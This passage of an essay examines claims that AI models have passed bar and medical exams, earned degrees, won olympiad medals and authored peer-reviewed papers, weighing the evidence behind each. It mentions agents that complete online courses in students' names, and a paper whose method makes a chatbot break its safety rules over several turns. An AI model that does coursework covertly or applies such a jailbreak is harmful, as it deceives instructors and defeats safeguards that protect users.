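The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. For the others Martínez had to estimate the distribution. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the first-timers' average as 287.6 and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, about 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and about 31% score below the pass mark. Removing everyone who failed leaves 69% of the candidates, of whom 62 − 31 = 31 points' worth did worse than GPT-4. Dividing 31 by 69 gives 45%. (Martínez's abstract says 48%, but his results and this calculation give 45%.)

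The right row to use depends on the claim. Newspapers wrote that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of lawyers, and only the last row can test that claim, because people who fail don't become lawyers. A law school that wanted to compare GPT-4 with its graduating class would use the row for first-timers. The February row is of little use. Even the last row understates how well lawyers could score, since candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark and have little reason to try.

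OpenAI's separate claim that GPT-4 passed holds up fairly well. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half 50 times and got 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original 75.7%. This partly answers the complaint in *Caveat Lector* that nobody had replicated the result. The written score is less certain because the researchers who ran the simulated examination marked the essays themselves, without the official rubric or the examiners' training, by comparing them with good answers published by the state of Maryland. If their marks were 9 points too generous, GPT-4 would fall to about the 24th percentile of first-timers on the written work but would still pass. It would fail only if the marks were too generous by more than 28 points.

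Those researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. In their paper they had admitted that marking essays involves judgement, but thought an error large enough to reverse the pass was unlikely because there were several reviewers. They are probably right about the pass. Martínez has a much stronger case on the percentile, even allowing for his assumptions, because the February figure rests on an unrepresentative group whatever the shape of the curve. His correction still shows progress between models, with GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile among first-time test-takers and GPT-4 at the 62nd.

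The wording of the prompt also affected the score. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. Those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles of July candidates, so the higher result is partly due to the person who wrote the prompt.

GPT-4's results on the Uniform Bar Examination don't show whether it can handle a client's case. The exam tests general principles rather than the law of any one state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 did worst on the written tasks, which are closer to lawyers' work.

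### Medical examinations and patients

Medical results show how easily percentiles exaggerate a change. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) used the 2021 in-service examination for plastic surgeons in training, which checks their progress but does not license them and involves no surgery. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 78%. That moved the score from the 3rd percentile to the 97th among 1,255 trainees, because the trainees' marks lie close together. Scores rose from 45% to 82% on questions about the hand and lower limb, but only from 63% to 69% on those about the skull and face.

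In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored more than 20 points above the pass mark on the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

A doctor's licence requires more than passing an examination, since she must also spend years seeing patients under supervision. In practice she has to find out which facts are relevant, whereas an examination question already includes them. For example, a question might describe a 58-year-old man who is short of breath and has a swollen calf after a long flight. The examiner included the calf and the flight because they point to a blood clot in the lung. At home, the same man might type only that he is out of breath, because he doesn't know that his calf is relevant, and a good doctor would ask about other symptoms and recent travel.

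Bean and others at Oxford tested this step in a randomised study, separate from the review of benchmarks. The models did well alone, but members of the public who used them did not. A model's own score was therefore a poor guide to how well the public would do with its help.

Either the user or the model could cause such a gap. The user may leave out an important fact, or get good advice and not recognise it. The model's replies may omit a necessary question, or include the right answer among several wrong ones. Developers can work on the model's replies, so a result for one model may not hold for its successors. But a higher licensing score would not show that this work had succeeded, because the examiner would still be providing the details about the calf and the flight.

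## Completing a whole degree

A licensing examination takes a day or two, and a bachelor's degree takes three or four years. In that time a student does several things that a written examination can hardly test. She learns new material in class and keeps working when deadlines from several courses fall in the same week. When a laboratory experiment goes wrong, she has to work out whether the equipment, her technique or the theory is at fault. She also spends months on a final project, choosing part of the problem herself. The university then issues a transcript with marks from dozens of examiners, and an employer can ask the registrar whether it is genuine.

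Researchers who test AI models on degrees have mostly used the questions, which can be entered as text. Three large studies did this with GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Their scores are now out of date, but anyone who claims that a newer model could earn a degree faces the same methodological problems.

### The perfect score at MIT

On 15 June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues announced in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could answer every question on a test drawn from MIT courses. They had collected 4,550 questions from problem sets, midterms and finals in 30 courses across eight majors in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The test was a random sample of 288 of these, excluding any that relied on images.

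GPT-4 first answered the 288 questions without help and marked its own answers, giving full marks to 90%. The researchers then retried the questions it had failed. The share with full marks rose to 93% when they added similar questions with solutions to the prompt, 95% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, 97% when they had the model criticise its own answers, and 100% when they told it to answer as an expert in the subject.

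Only failed answers were retried, so the score could rise but never fall. A student taking an exam isn't told which of her answers are wrong and given four more tries. Retries also give the marker more chances to accept a wrong answer. If the marker accepts one wrong answer in five, independently each time, a question that the model cannot solve has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of earning full marks within five attempts.

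Three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper the next morning and within two hours suspected a problem with the questions. Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023) reports that ten of them were unsolvable, so a perfect score meant that either the answers had leaked or the marking was wrong. The students found that some of the worked examples, which the researchers had picked for their similarity to the question, gave away its solution. The program also used the recorded correct answer to decide whether to try another prompt.

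Chowdhuri and colleagues then reran the first stage, without worked examples, and marked 96 of the answers by hand with help from volunteers. About 58% were correct, 32% were wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. The marking was unfinished, and a sample of 96 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But even if all the invalid and mostly correct answers counted as correct, the score would be about 68%, far below the 90% reported when GPT-4 graded its own answers.

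Iddo Drori, the researcher who had posted the paper, withdrew it after nine days. Three of his co-authors, all MIT professors, said he had posted it without the consent of many of the co-authors, and ended their statement with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The paper gave no reason to think it could, since even a valid score of 100% would have covered only problem sets and examinations, with no final project and none of the humanities subjects that MIT requires.

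### Fifty courses at EPFL

Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) did a more careful study at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* examined how easily students could pass with a chatbot's help. The researchers collected 5,579 questions in English and French from past examinations, assignments and exercises in 50 courses, and gave each one to GPT-4 using eight different prompts.

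With the simplest prompt, 55.9% of answers were right, close to the students' 58% at MIT. Taking the most common of eight answers to each question raised this to 65.8%, and at least one of the eight was correct for 85.1% of questions. A user who knows nothing about the subject can pick the most common answer, but only someone who can recognise a good answer gets near 85%. The gap of about 19 points is a rough measure of what a knowledgeable helper could add, so a milestone that requires autonomy should use 65.8%.

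GPT-4 marked the open-ended answers here too, but Borges and colleagues compared a sample of its marks with human markers' marks. GPT-4 was more generous by only about 2.75% on average.

They then grouped the courses by degree programme and counted how many GPT-4 would pass at different pass marks, using the majority vote.

| Programme | Courses passed at 50% | At 60% | At 70% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
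| Engineering, first year | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Physics, bachelor's | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Computer science, bachelor's | 92% | 67% | 50% |
| Computer science, master's | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Data science, master's | 90% | 70% | 30% |

A degree is harder than these percentages suggest, because a student has to pass nearly every required course. If results were independent, a machine with a 90% chance of passing each of forty courses would pass all forty only about 1.5% of the time. One resit per course would raise that to about 67%.

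But GPT-4 did consistently worse in courses with mathematical derivations than in those where students write code or prose, so its failures weren't independent, and it might well have failed a resit for the same reason. This also explains why it passed more of the master's courses in computer science than the bachelor's courses, which contain more derivations.

The answer to the question in the title was therefore no, at least for GPT-4 with a pass mark of 60%. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 passed every sampled course in two of these programmes, but the samples covered only a third to two-thirds of the required courses and left out projects.

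### Markers who did not know

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) created accounts for 33 fake students at the University of Reading in England. They submitted 63 scripts by GPT-4 to online examinations in five psychology modules, for which real students submitted 1,134 scripts. All the scripts were marked by people who knew nothing about the test.

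Some examinations asked for four short answers in two and a half hours, and others for a 1,500-word essay in eight hours. Students took them at home and could use books and the internet. The researchers pasted each question into a fixed prompt and submitted the output, editing it only to remove reference lists and join the parts of long essays. They did not try to disguise its style.

Markers failed to detect 94% of GPT-4's scripts, catching about four. GPT-4's grades averaged half a grade boundary above the students', or about five marks where a degree class spans ten. In 83.4% of cases, GPT-4's scripts would have outscored an equal number of student scripts drawn at random from the same module.

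Of the three studies, this one has the strongest scoring, because the university's own markers applied their usual standards to both kinds of candidate. The comparison with people is less reliable, since some of the real students may have used a chatbot too. Only three of GPT-4's scripts were for a third-year module, and the fake students existed only for their examinations, so unlike real third-year students they had not completed the first two years.

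### From examinations to whole courses

In 2025 engineers at the University of Illinois gave ChatGPT all the assessments of a course on control systems, the methods that keep an aircraft steady or a motor at the right speed. The university's *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost* reports that it got an A on structured mathematical homework but 62, a D, on open-ended problems, which required the most reasoning. Its score for the semester was 82, a low B that would be the only grade on a transcript. The class averaged 84.85.

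Since then, AI agents have removed the need for the student to copy questions back and forth. These are programs in which a language model operates a computer by itself, and they can use colleges' teaching websites. By November 2025, instructors at California's community colleges were reporting agents that logged in to Canvas, a popular teaching platform, and did the quizzes, discussions and assignments, according to California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025).

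In early 2026 Advait Paliwal, who had left a master's programme at Brown University, launched Einstein, an agent designed for Canvas. According to a news report on the launch, reproduced in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), agents can now complete entire online courses. In a sales pitch quoted on the educator's blog NeuroDojo (2026), the maker of one such agent promised that it would watch the videos, read the documents and hand in original work from the student's account.

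Some instructors believe the claims. Anna Mills, who teaches academic reading and writing online, asks students for drafts, personal connections and shared notes on the readings. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, she expects that an agent could do much of the course anyway.

She is probably right, because GPT-4 could already write passable answers in 2023, and the agent mainly adds the ability to find the assignment and submit it. Still, sellers have an interest in exaggerating, and teachers know only about the agents they notice. A college could easily get better evidence by repeating the Reading experiment with an entire online course, letting an agent work unaided from the first login to the final grade without telling the markers.

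### The machines that enrolled

A few institutions have admitted machines openly.

| Machine | What the institution required | What it granted | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bina48 (California, 2017) | Discussions, a debate and a presentation in one course | Certificate of participation | "Superior quality" |
| Flynn (Vienna, 2025) | Portfolio, interview and suitability test, then coursework | A place on a digital arts programme | Praise from lecturers, but no grades |
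| Xueba 01 (Shanghai, 2025) | Four years of training, reports and performances; no entrance test reported | A doctoral place and a "virtual" student number | Its builder's opinion of its movements |

Bina48 is a talking robot bust modelled on a real woman, Bina Aspen. It joined a philosophy of love course at Notre Dame de Namur University by Skype, with 31 human classmates. Axios reported that it earned a grade of "superior quality", while Inside Higher Ed mentions only a certificate signed by the provost. William Barry, who taught the course, had helped to prepare the robot for it and hoped to reassure students about AI, so he was not an independent examiner. Bina48 also took part in a debate against students from the military academy at West Point. An outside judge, a former mayor, declared Bina48's side the winner, but the robot had human teammates and nobody reported how much it contributed.

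Two students at the University of Applied Arts Vienna, Chiara Kristler and Marcin Ratajczyk, built Flynn from existing programs for language, speech and images, and entered it in the real selection process for their own degree programme. When asked in the interview what it thought of human students, Flynn replied, "That's a loaded question!" Min (2025) reports in *This AI successfully applied to become an art student at a university* that the head of the department, Liz Haas, liked the portfolio and found no written rule that students must be human.

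The university planned to grade Flynn like any other student, and Flynn could in theory earn a diploma. However, *Meet Flynn* (Wu, 2025) reports that Kristler and Ratajczyk choose among the images it generates and adjust its stored memories. Someone also has to set it up on a laptop for every class. Creative Austria's *BETWEEN CODE AND CARE* (2025) notes that a museum in Linz exhibited Flynn from August 2025 to February 2026 as a work by the pair's artist collective. An art school can reasonably grade such a work, but it would partly be grading the two artists.

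Xueba 01, whose name means roughly "top student", is a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall. Zhu (2025) reports that at a conference in July 2025 it received a letter admitting it to a full-time doctorate at the Shanghai Theatre Academy, which describes the project as a reform of postgraduate teaching. According to *Humanoid robot enrolls in doctoral drama program* (Wang, 2025), the curriculum includes acting, body control and "doctoral task challenges", and the robot is due to join human doctoral students in class at a later stage.

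The robot's supervisors are too close to it to be its only judges. Li Qingdu led the team that built it and founded the company that produced it, while Yang Qingqing designed its appearance. Yang told Zhu that she would value the experiment even if it missed its teaching goals, because the process was itself performance art. That is a good attitude for an artist, but it doesn't establish what would count as the robot failing.

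### Whether a machine has met Goertzel's condition

Ben Goertzel wanted a machine to enrol at a university, pass the same classes as people and earn the degree. No machine is known to have done all three. Agents may already be able to pass enough online courses to make up a degree, but they do it in a student's name, so the university credits the student. The machines Flynn and Xueba 01 enrolled under their own names, but outsiders cannot see their marks or tell how much of the work was done by their makers.

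An agent that enrolled openly in an online degree and passed would satisfy Goertzel's wording. It would also show for the first time that an agent could work through years of assignments without losing track of what it was doing.

If the agent already knew the syllabus, completing the degree would not show that it could learn. To test this, a first-year course could, for example, introduce an invented programming language that a third-year project would require. The agent could keep its own notes, as students do, and the university could record any human help.

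Laboratory work is also untested, and an online degree in a subject such as computer science could avoid it altogether.

Xueba 01 could provide some evidence of learning by the time its programme ends in 2029. It is studying the movements of Chinese opera from recordings of professional performers. Li admits in Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025) that the robot still lacks smoothness and aesthetic appeal. Independent judges could watch its performances from each year in random order, without knowing the dates. They would also need a list of what the engineers had changed between performances, since a robot with better motors may move more gracefully without learning anything.

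## Olympiad medals and questions at doctoral level

AI companies rarely wait for a machine to complete a degree before claiming that it has more than undergraduate ability. They usually cite its results in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that many mathematics graduates would find very hard, or on questions written by specialists in fields where people take doctorates.

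### How the olympiad is set and marked

Each country can send six students, who must be under 20 and not at university. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems without calculators or notes, and they must prove their answers. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the problems should be new. Participating countries propose them, a committee in the host country draws up a secret shortlist, and a jury of the team leaders chooses six.

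Each problem is worth up to seven points. The host's markers, called coordinators, and the student's team leader read each proof separately, then meet to agree on a mark using a scheme the jury approved beforehand. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, a coordinator who blogs as vEnhance (2025) recalls a 2024 problem on which most solutions earned 0, 1 or 7, so a promising start earned very little credit.

About half of the students win medals, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes. About one student in twelve therefore wins gold, and the score needed depends on how hard that year's problems were.

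### The gold scores of 2025

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a program can check every step of a proof, and the systems took two to three days.

A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model each scored 35, the gold cutoff. Both wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limits and solved every problem except the sixth. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that IMO coordinators marked Gemini's proofs by the criteria they used for students. Google DeepMind had trained this version on extra proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some general tips on IMO problems. *Notes on Generative AI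 for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as general-purpose. Three former medallists, rather than IMO coordinators, marked the OpenAI model's proofs independently and agreed on the scores, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*.

Some people close to the contest objected to describing AI results as "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), a personal account of the event, calls claims of official grading misrepresentations at best, because consulting a couple of coordinators is not the full marking process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that no formal rules governed AI participation, and that students' scores are published even if they are zero. A company could presumably have withheld a poor result.

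The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Gemini's score, and Google DeepMind published the proofs, so anyone can check them. But in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar says that the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing power a company used or whether people had helped. The claim that both systems worked autonomously therefore depends on their makers' statements.

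The 2025 problems were also a poor test of the best systems. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts only one hard problem that year. Solving everything except the hard problems usually earns 28 points, but in 2025 it earned 35, a score shared by 45 students. The gold cutoff rose too, so gold was about as rare as ever among students, but it showed little about whether a machine could solve a hard problem.

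### The perfect scores of 2026

The 2026 problems tested this better. A gold medal required only 29 points, and seven of the 666 students got full marks. Several AI systems reportedly also got full marks, but under very different conditions.

| System | Score | Who marked the proofs | Conditions |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Celia (Huawei) and dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | IMO organisers | Problems supplied after the students' exam, with a deadline |
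| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 | AI agents based on Claude | An investor's own test |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | Another AI model, with a review by three former medallists | Researchers' own test |
| Nemotron system (Nvidia) | 30 | IMO graders | Contest time limits, no internet or outside tools |

The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced their own results. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), neither company published enough detail for outsiders to compare the computing power or the number of attempts.

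The investor in the second row is Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that much of the press treated his results as equivalent to the two that the IMO had graded. His markers were built on Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic had a model among the candidates.

The result for Claude Fable 5 has better support. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used a stricter rule than the IMO's, giving no points to a proof with any essential step missing. It also shows how much the surrounding software affects scores. GLM 5.2, a weaker model, averaged 20.7 points in its provider's own coding agent, which is below the cutoff for a gold medal. It averaged 32.0, above the cutoff, in AutoFyn, the researchers' software for long tasks.

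None of the weaker models solved problem 3 in any of 18 runs, with either kind of software. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's system got only one point on each of problems 3 and 6. Unlike the gold scores of 2025, full marks in 2026 therefore required solving problems that other strong systems failed to solve.

### Google-proof questions

Olympiad problems draw only on pre-university mathematics. To show more advanced knowledge, developers often cite GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how researchers built this set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

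Experts wrote the questions, and other experts who had or were working towards doctorates in the same field tried to answer them. These experts got 65% right, or 74% discounting mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields then tried the questions with unrestricted web access. They spent an average of more than half an hour on each question and got 34% right.

Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The first condition helps remove ambiguous questions, and the second helps remove those that a clever person could look up.

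Guessing alone earns 25%. Someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, which gives a rough way to correct a score for guessing.

| Candidate | Questions | Score | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Non-experts with the web | All 448 | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | Diamond | 39% | 19% |
| Experts in the field | All 448 | 65% | 53% |
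| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Diamond | 95.45% | 94% |

Gemini missed nine questions and still had the highest score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* as of September 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs new models on GPQA because the test is saturated. Some of the nine questions may be flawed. LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the test's questions may be invalid. A candidate who answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 94%.

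Published figures for human experts on the Diamond questions range from 69.7% to 81.3%, so the best models are well ahead on either figure.

### One question worked through

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a guide to running the test, includes a question about two states that last for 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must choose the energy difference that would let a physicist clearly tell their energy levels apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts (eV).

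In quantum physics, a state that lasts for a time τ has a spread, or width, in its energy of about ħ/τ, where the constant ħ is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV seconds. The widths are 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV for the shorter-lived state and 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ eV for the longer-lived one. The gap must be clearly larger than the sum of the two widths, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV. Only 10⁻⁴ eV is large enough.

To answer this way, a candidate has to know one principle and one constant, do two divisions and compare the results. Many physics graduates could do that in a few minutes. A candidate could also find the answer without quantum physics, because a larger gap is always easier to see, so if only one option is right, it must be the largest. Most GPQA questions are presumably harder to answer with a shortcut, or the non-experts would have scored much higher than 34%.

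Unlike the candidate, a physicist in a laboratory would have to measure the lifetimes, check whether her instrument blurs the levels more than their short lifetimes do, and decide whether the gap was worth measuring.

### Harder questions and wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, was a response to models scoring above 90% on older tests of academic knowledge. Specialists around the world contributed its 2,500 questions, which cover dozens of subjects in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. Some questions include images, and each has a definite answer that a program can mark. The leading models scored below 10% when the exam came out.

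But the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems in four tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the fourth tier as research-level mathematics. A model can run code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. The marker checks only the answer, so the model, unlike an IMO contestant, does not have to prove it.

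When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *FrontierMath v2* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a corrected version by June 2026, which would be 36 of the 41 unpublished problems.

Before the corrections, expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem, and Epoch AI had estimated from a second review of a sample that about one in 20 contained an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the true share at 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong official answers, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the old version. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason for caution when comparing its models with others.

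### What "PhD-level" claims

Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert is easier to defend for knowledge than for research. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in fields where people take doctorates, but a doctorate requires an original contribution to the field.

People with specialist knowledge can often do research too, because they pick up much of that knowledge while training as researchers, but a language model can learn the answers from text alone. Calling the best models doctoral-level also understates their breadth, because few people with a doctorate in biology could answer the physics and chemistry questions as well.

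A model that scores high on fresh questions must know the field and be able to put known steps together. The 2026 olympiad is stronger evidence than GPQA that a model can reason through a new problem, because the olympiad problems appeared after the models in the AutoFyn study were trained and required whole proofs.

Neither kind of test shows whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, because the examiners choose the problems. A researcher must also notice when her own result is wrong, without an answer key. Marking only the final answer gives little evidence of whether a model can do this, but Nvidia's olympiad system provides some direct evidence.

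For each problem, three versions of Nemotron first wrote 384 attempted proofs. Two of the versions then gave 16 verdicts on each attempt, without seeing an official solution. If they judged a proof complete in all 16, the search stopped. Otherwise the system rewrote the most promising proofs in response to the criticisms and tried again, for up to eight rounds. It also chose which proof to submit.

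At the deadline, the system's own verdicts implied a score of about 32, while the IMO graders gave it 30. The difference came entirely from problems 3 and 6. The other four proofs earned the full 28 points, so the system seems to have given these two about four points between them, where the graders gave two. Its verdicts identified fairly well which problems it had failed to solve. However, Moshkov and colleagues found that a separate jury of AI models overrated the same two proofs, and they suspect a shared blind spot. More opinions from similar models might not have caught the errors.

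The FrontierMath corrections are more encouraging. An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, all of which had passed expert review, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right. People still had to check the flags before Epoch AI published the corrections. The reviewers also knew that each problem was supposed to have one definite answer, which a doctoral student often cannot assume about her own problem.

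## Publishing a research paper as first author

A research paper has no answer key, so a journal or conference sends it to a few specialists, called peer reviewers, and an editor decides from their reports whether to publish it. In most sciences the first author listed is the person who did most of the work, so a first-authored paper is often a doctoral student's earliest public evidence that she can do research.

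Reviewers see only the manuscript. They rarely rerun the experiments, and nobody asks them whether the author could do such research again. Employers infer that the author could, because a student seldom gets a paper accepted without months of practice at research. As with examinations, this inference may not hold for a machine.

### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The AI Scientist is a program meant to do all the work of a machine-learning paper, a field in which most experiments consist of running code. Researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with university colleagues. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe its four stages in the journal Nature:

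1. The program proposes research ideas within a field that a person has specified. For each idea it writes a title, a reason to pursue it and a plan of experiments. It then searches the literature and discards ideas that too closely resemble published work.
2. It writes the code for the experiments and runs it. If the code crashes, the program uses the error message to attempt a repair. If the code works, a model that can read images checks the graphs for faults such as unclear labels.
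3. It fills in a blank conference template section by section, using notes it took after each experiment. It looks for related papers over 20 rounds of searching and writes a justification for each one it cites.
4. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

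In the more autonomous version, the second stage is a branching search in which each new experiment modifies the code of an earlier one. The program sometimes tries to fix a broken experiment and otherwise refines one of the more promising ones. It first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes or changes parts of the method to see which matter.

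In one run, the program investigated shortcuts, which are clues that let a model reach the right answer for the wrong reason. It coloured the handwritten digits of MNIST so that a model could rely on colour instead of shape, then tested whether slowing down part of the model's learning would make the model rely less on colour. Later versions of the code fixed a crash, balanced the combinations of colour and digit, and added two collections of photographs. A graduate student would recognise this as ordinary work. The program takes between several hours and a little over 15 hours to go from idea to manuscript.

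### Three papers at a workshop

Lu and colleagues then tested the program's papers on human reviewers, with permission from the leaders of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They chose a smaller event attached to ICLR 2025, a workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked as hoped. Reviewers knew that machines had written a few of the 43 papers under review, but not which ones.

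The researchers submitted three papers. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept", which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the best paper, but the researchers had decided beforehand to withdraw all three because the field had no agreed rules for publishing such work.

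Sakana AI calls this the first fully AI-generated paper to pass "a rigorous human peer-review process". The Nature paper is more careful, noting that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and that the program cannot yet meet the workshop's standard consistently. The researchers also reviewed the three papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

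The workshop's theme also helped. The successful paper reported a negative result, which is hard to publish in most places, but the organisers wanted such results.

People also chose which papers to submit. They filtered the program's output at every stage, checking whether each idea suited the workshop, whether the code correctly implemented it and whether the manuscript was properly formatted. Lu and colleagues reply that without the filtering the program would still have written the same three papers, along with others, at greater cost. This is a good defence of the claim that a machine wrote the papers, since nobody edited them, but a weaker defence of the claim that a machine got one of three accepted, because a system that submitted everything it wrote would presumably have had a lower success rate. Deciding whether code really tests an idea is also part of an author's job. According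 to the Nature paper's statement of contributions, three of the researchers read and validated many of the generated papers to select the submissions.

The program relied on models from 2025 or earlier, which companies have since replaced. When Lu and colleagues ran it with older and newer models, the Automated Reviewer scored the newer models' papers higher. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what such a program could do now.

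### How much of an acceptance is luck

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent peer review is. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees, neither of which knew the other's decisions. In 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. In 2021, according to Lu and colleagues, the second committee rejected 52% of the papers that the first had accepted and accepted 17% of those that the first had rejected.

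Suppose 100 papers come in and the first committee accepts 25. At those rates, the second committee also accepts 25, but only 12 of them are papers the first accepted. If the committees had picked at random, they would both have accepted about six of the same papers. So reviewers do recognise quality, but a single acceptance is weak evidence of it.

Luck matters more when someone submits several papers and announces only the best result. If three papers each have an independent 30% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

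| Chance for each paper | Exactly one of three accepted | At least one of three | At least one of ten |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 24% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 44% | 66% | 97% |
| 70% | 19% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The AI Scientist had one success in three, which would be unsurprising in any row of this table. That result could have come from a system whose papers usually fail or one whose papers usually pass. The scores of 6, 7 and 6 are a little more informative, because three reviewers independently leaned towards acceptance.

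A larger trial could settle the matter. Suppose a laboratory announced in advance that it would submit 20 papers, without filtering them, to a conference with a 32% acceptance rate. A system as good as the typical submitter would get about six accepted, and would get two or fewer only about 2% of the time. Reviewers are volunteers who already have too many papers, so conferences have good reason to refuse. The trial's organisers should therefore probably pay for the reviewing.

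Conferences sometimes reject papers for reasons unrelated to their content. argmin's blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* describes how the machine-learning conference ICML hid watermarks in the files it sent to reviewers in 2026, to catch those who used language models after being assigned to a policy that banned them. The organisers flagged about 800 reviews and rejected about 500 papers whose authors had broken the rule as reviewers. The post calls the whole conference reviewing process "already meaningless".

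Conference acceptance decisions are not purely random. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author among the conference's reviewers. ICLR reports that it rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other submissions. Reviewing experience is only a rough sign of expertise, but if decisions were purely random, both groups would have similar acceptance rates.

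Reviewers can still miss errors that anyone could find with a search engine. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. One paper cited "John Doe and Jane Smith". GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it had an interest in finding the problem, but only about 1% of the papers were affected. ICLR (2026) has since rejected without review all submissions with invented references confirmed by its staff. At least three people looked at each flagged paper before it was rejected. Inaccurate citations are also a common fault of the AI Scientist, so this check makes the test slightly harder for machines.

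### Zochi and a conference for AI authors

Two start-ups made similar claims at about the same time as Sakana AI. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier preprint about Sakana's program, cites a technical report on Intology's system Zochi and Autoscience's announcement that its system Carl was the first to produce peer-reviewed research.

In May 2025 Intology announced that the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology, had accepted one of Zochi's papers for the main proceedings. The paper presents an automated way to get a chatbot to break its safety rules over several turns of conversation. ACL's main conference accepts about one submission in five, so acceptance was much harder to get than at the workshop. Intology says that people only drew the figures, tidied the citations and made small corrections. This is the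 company's own account, whereas Lu and colleagues had a published protocol and the organisers' cooperation. The proceedings list two people, and not Zochi, as the authors.

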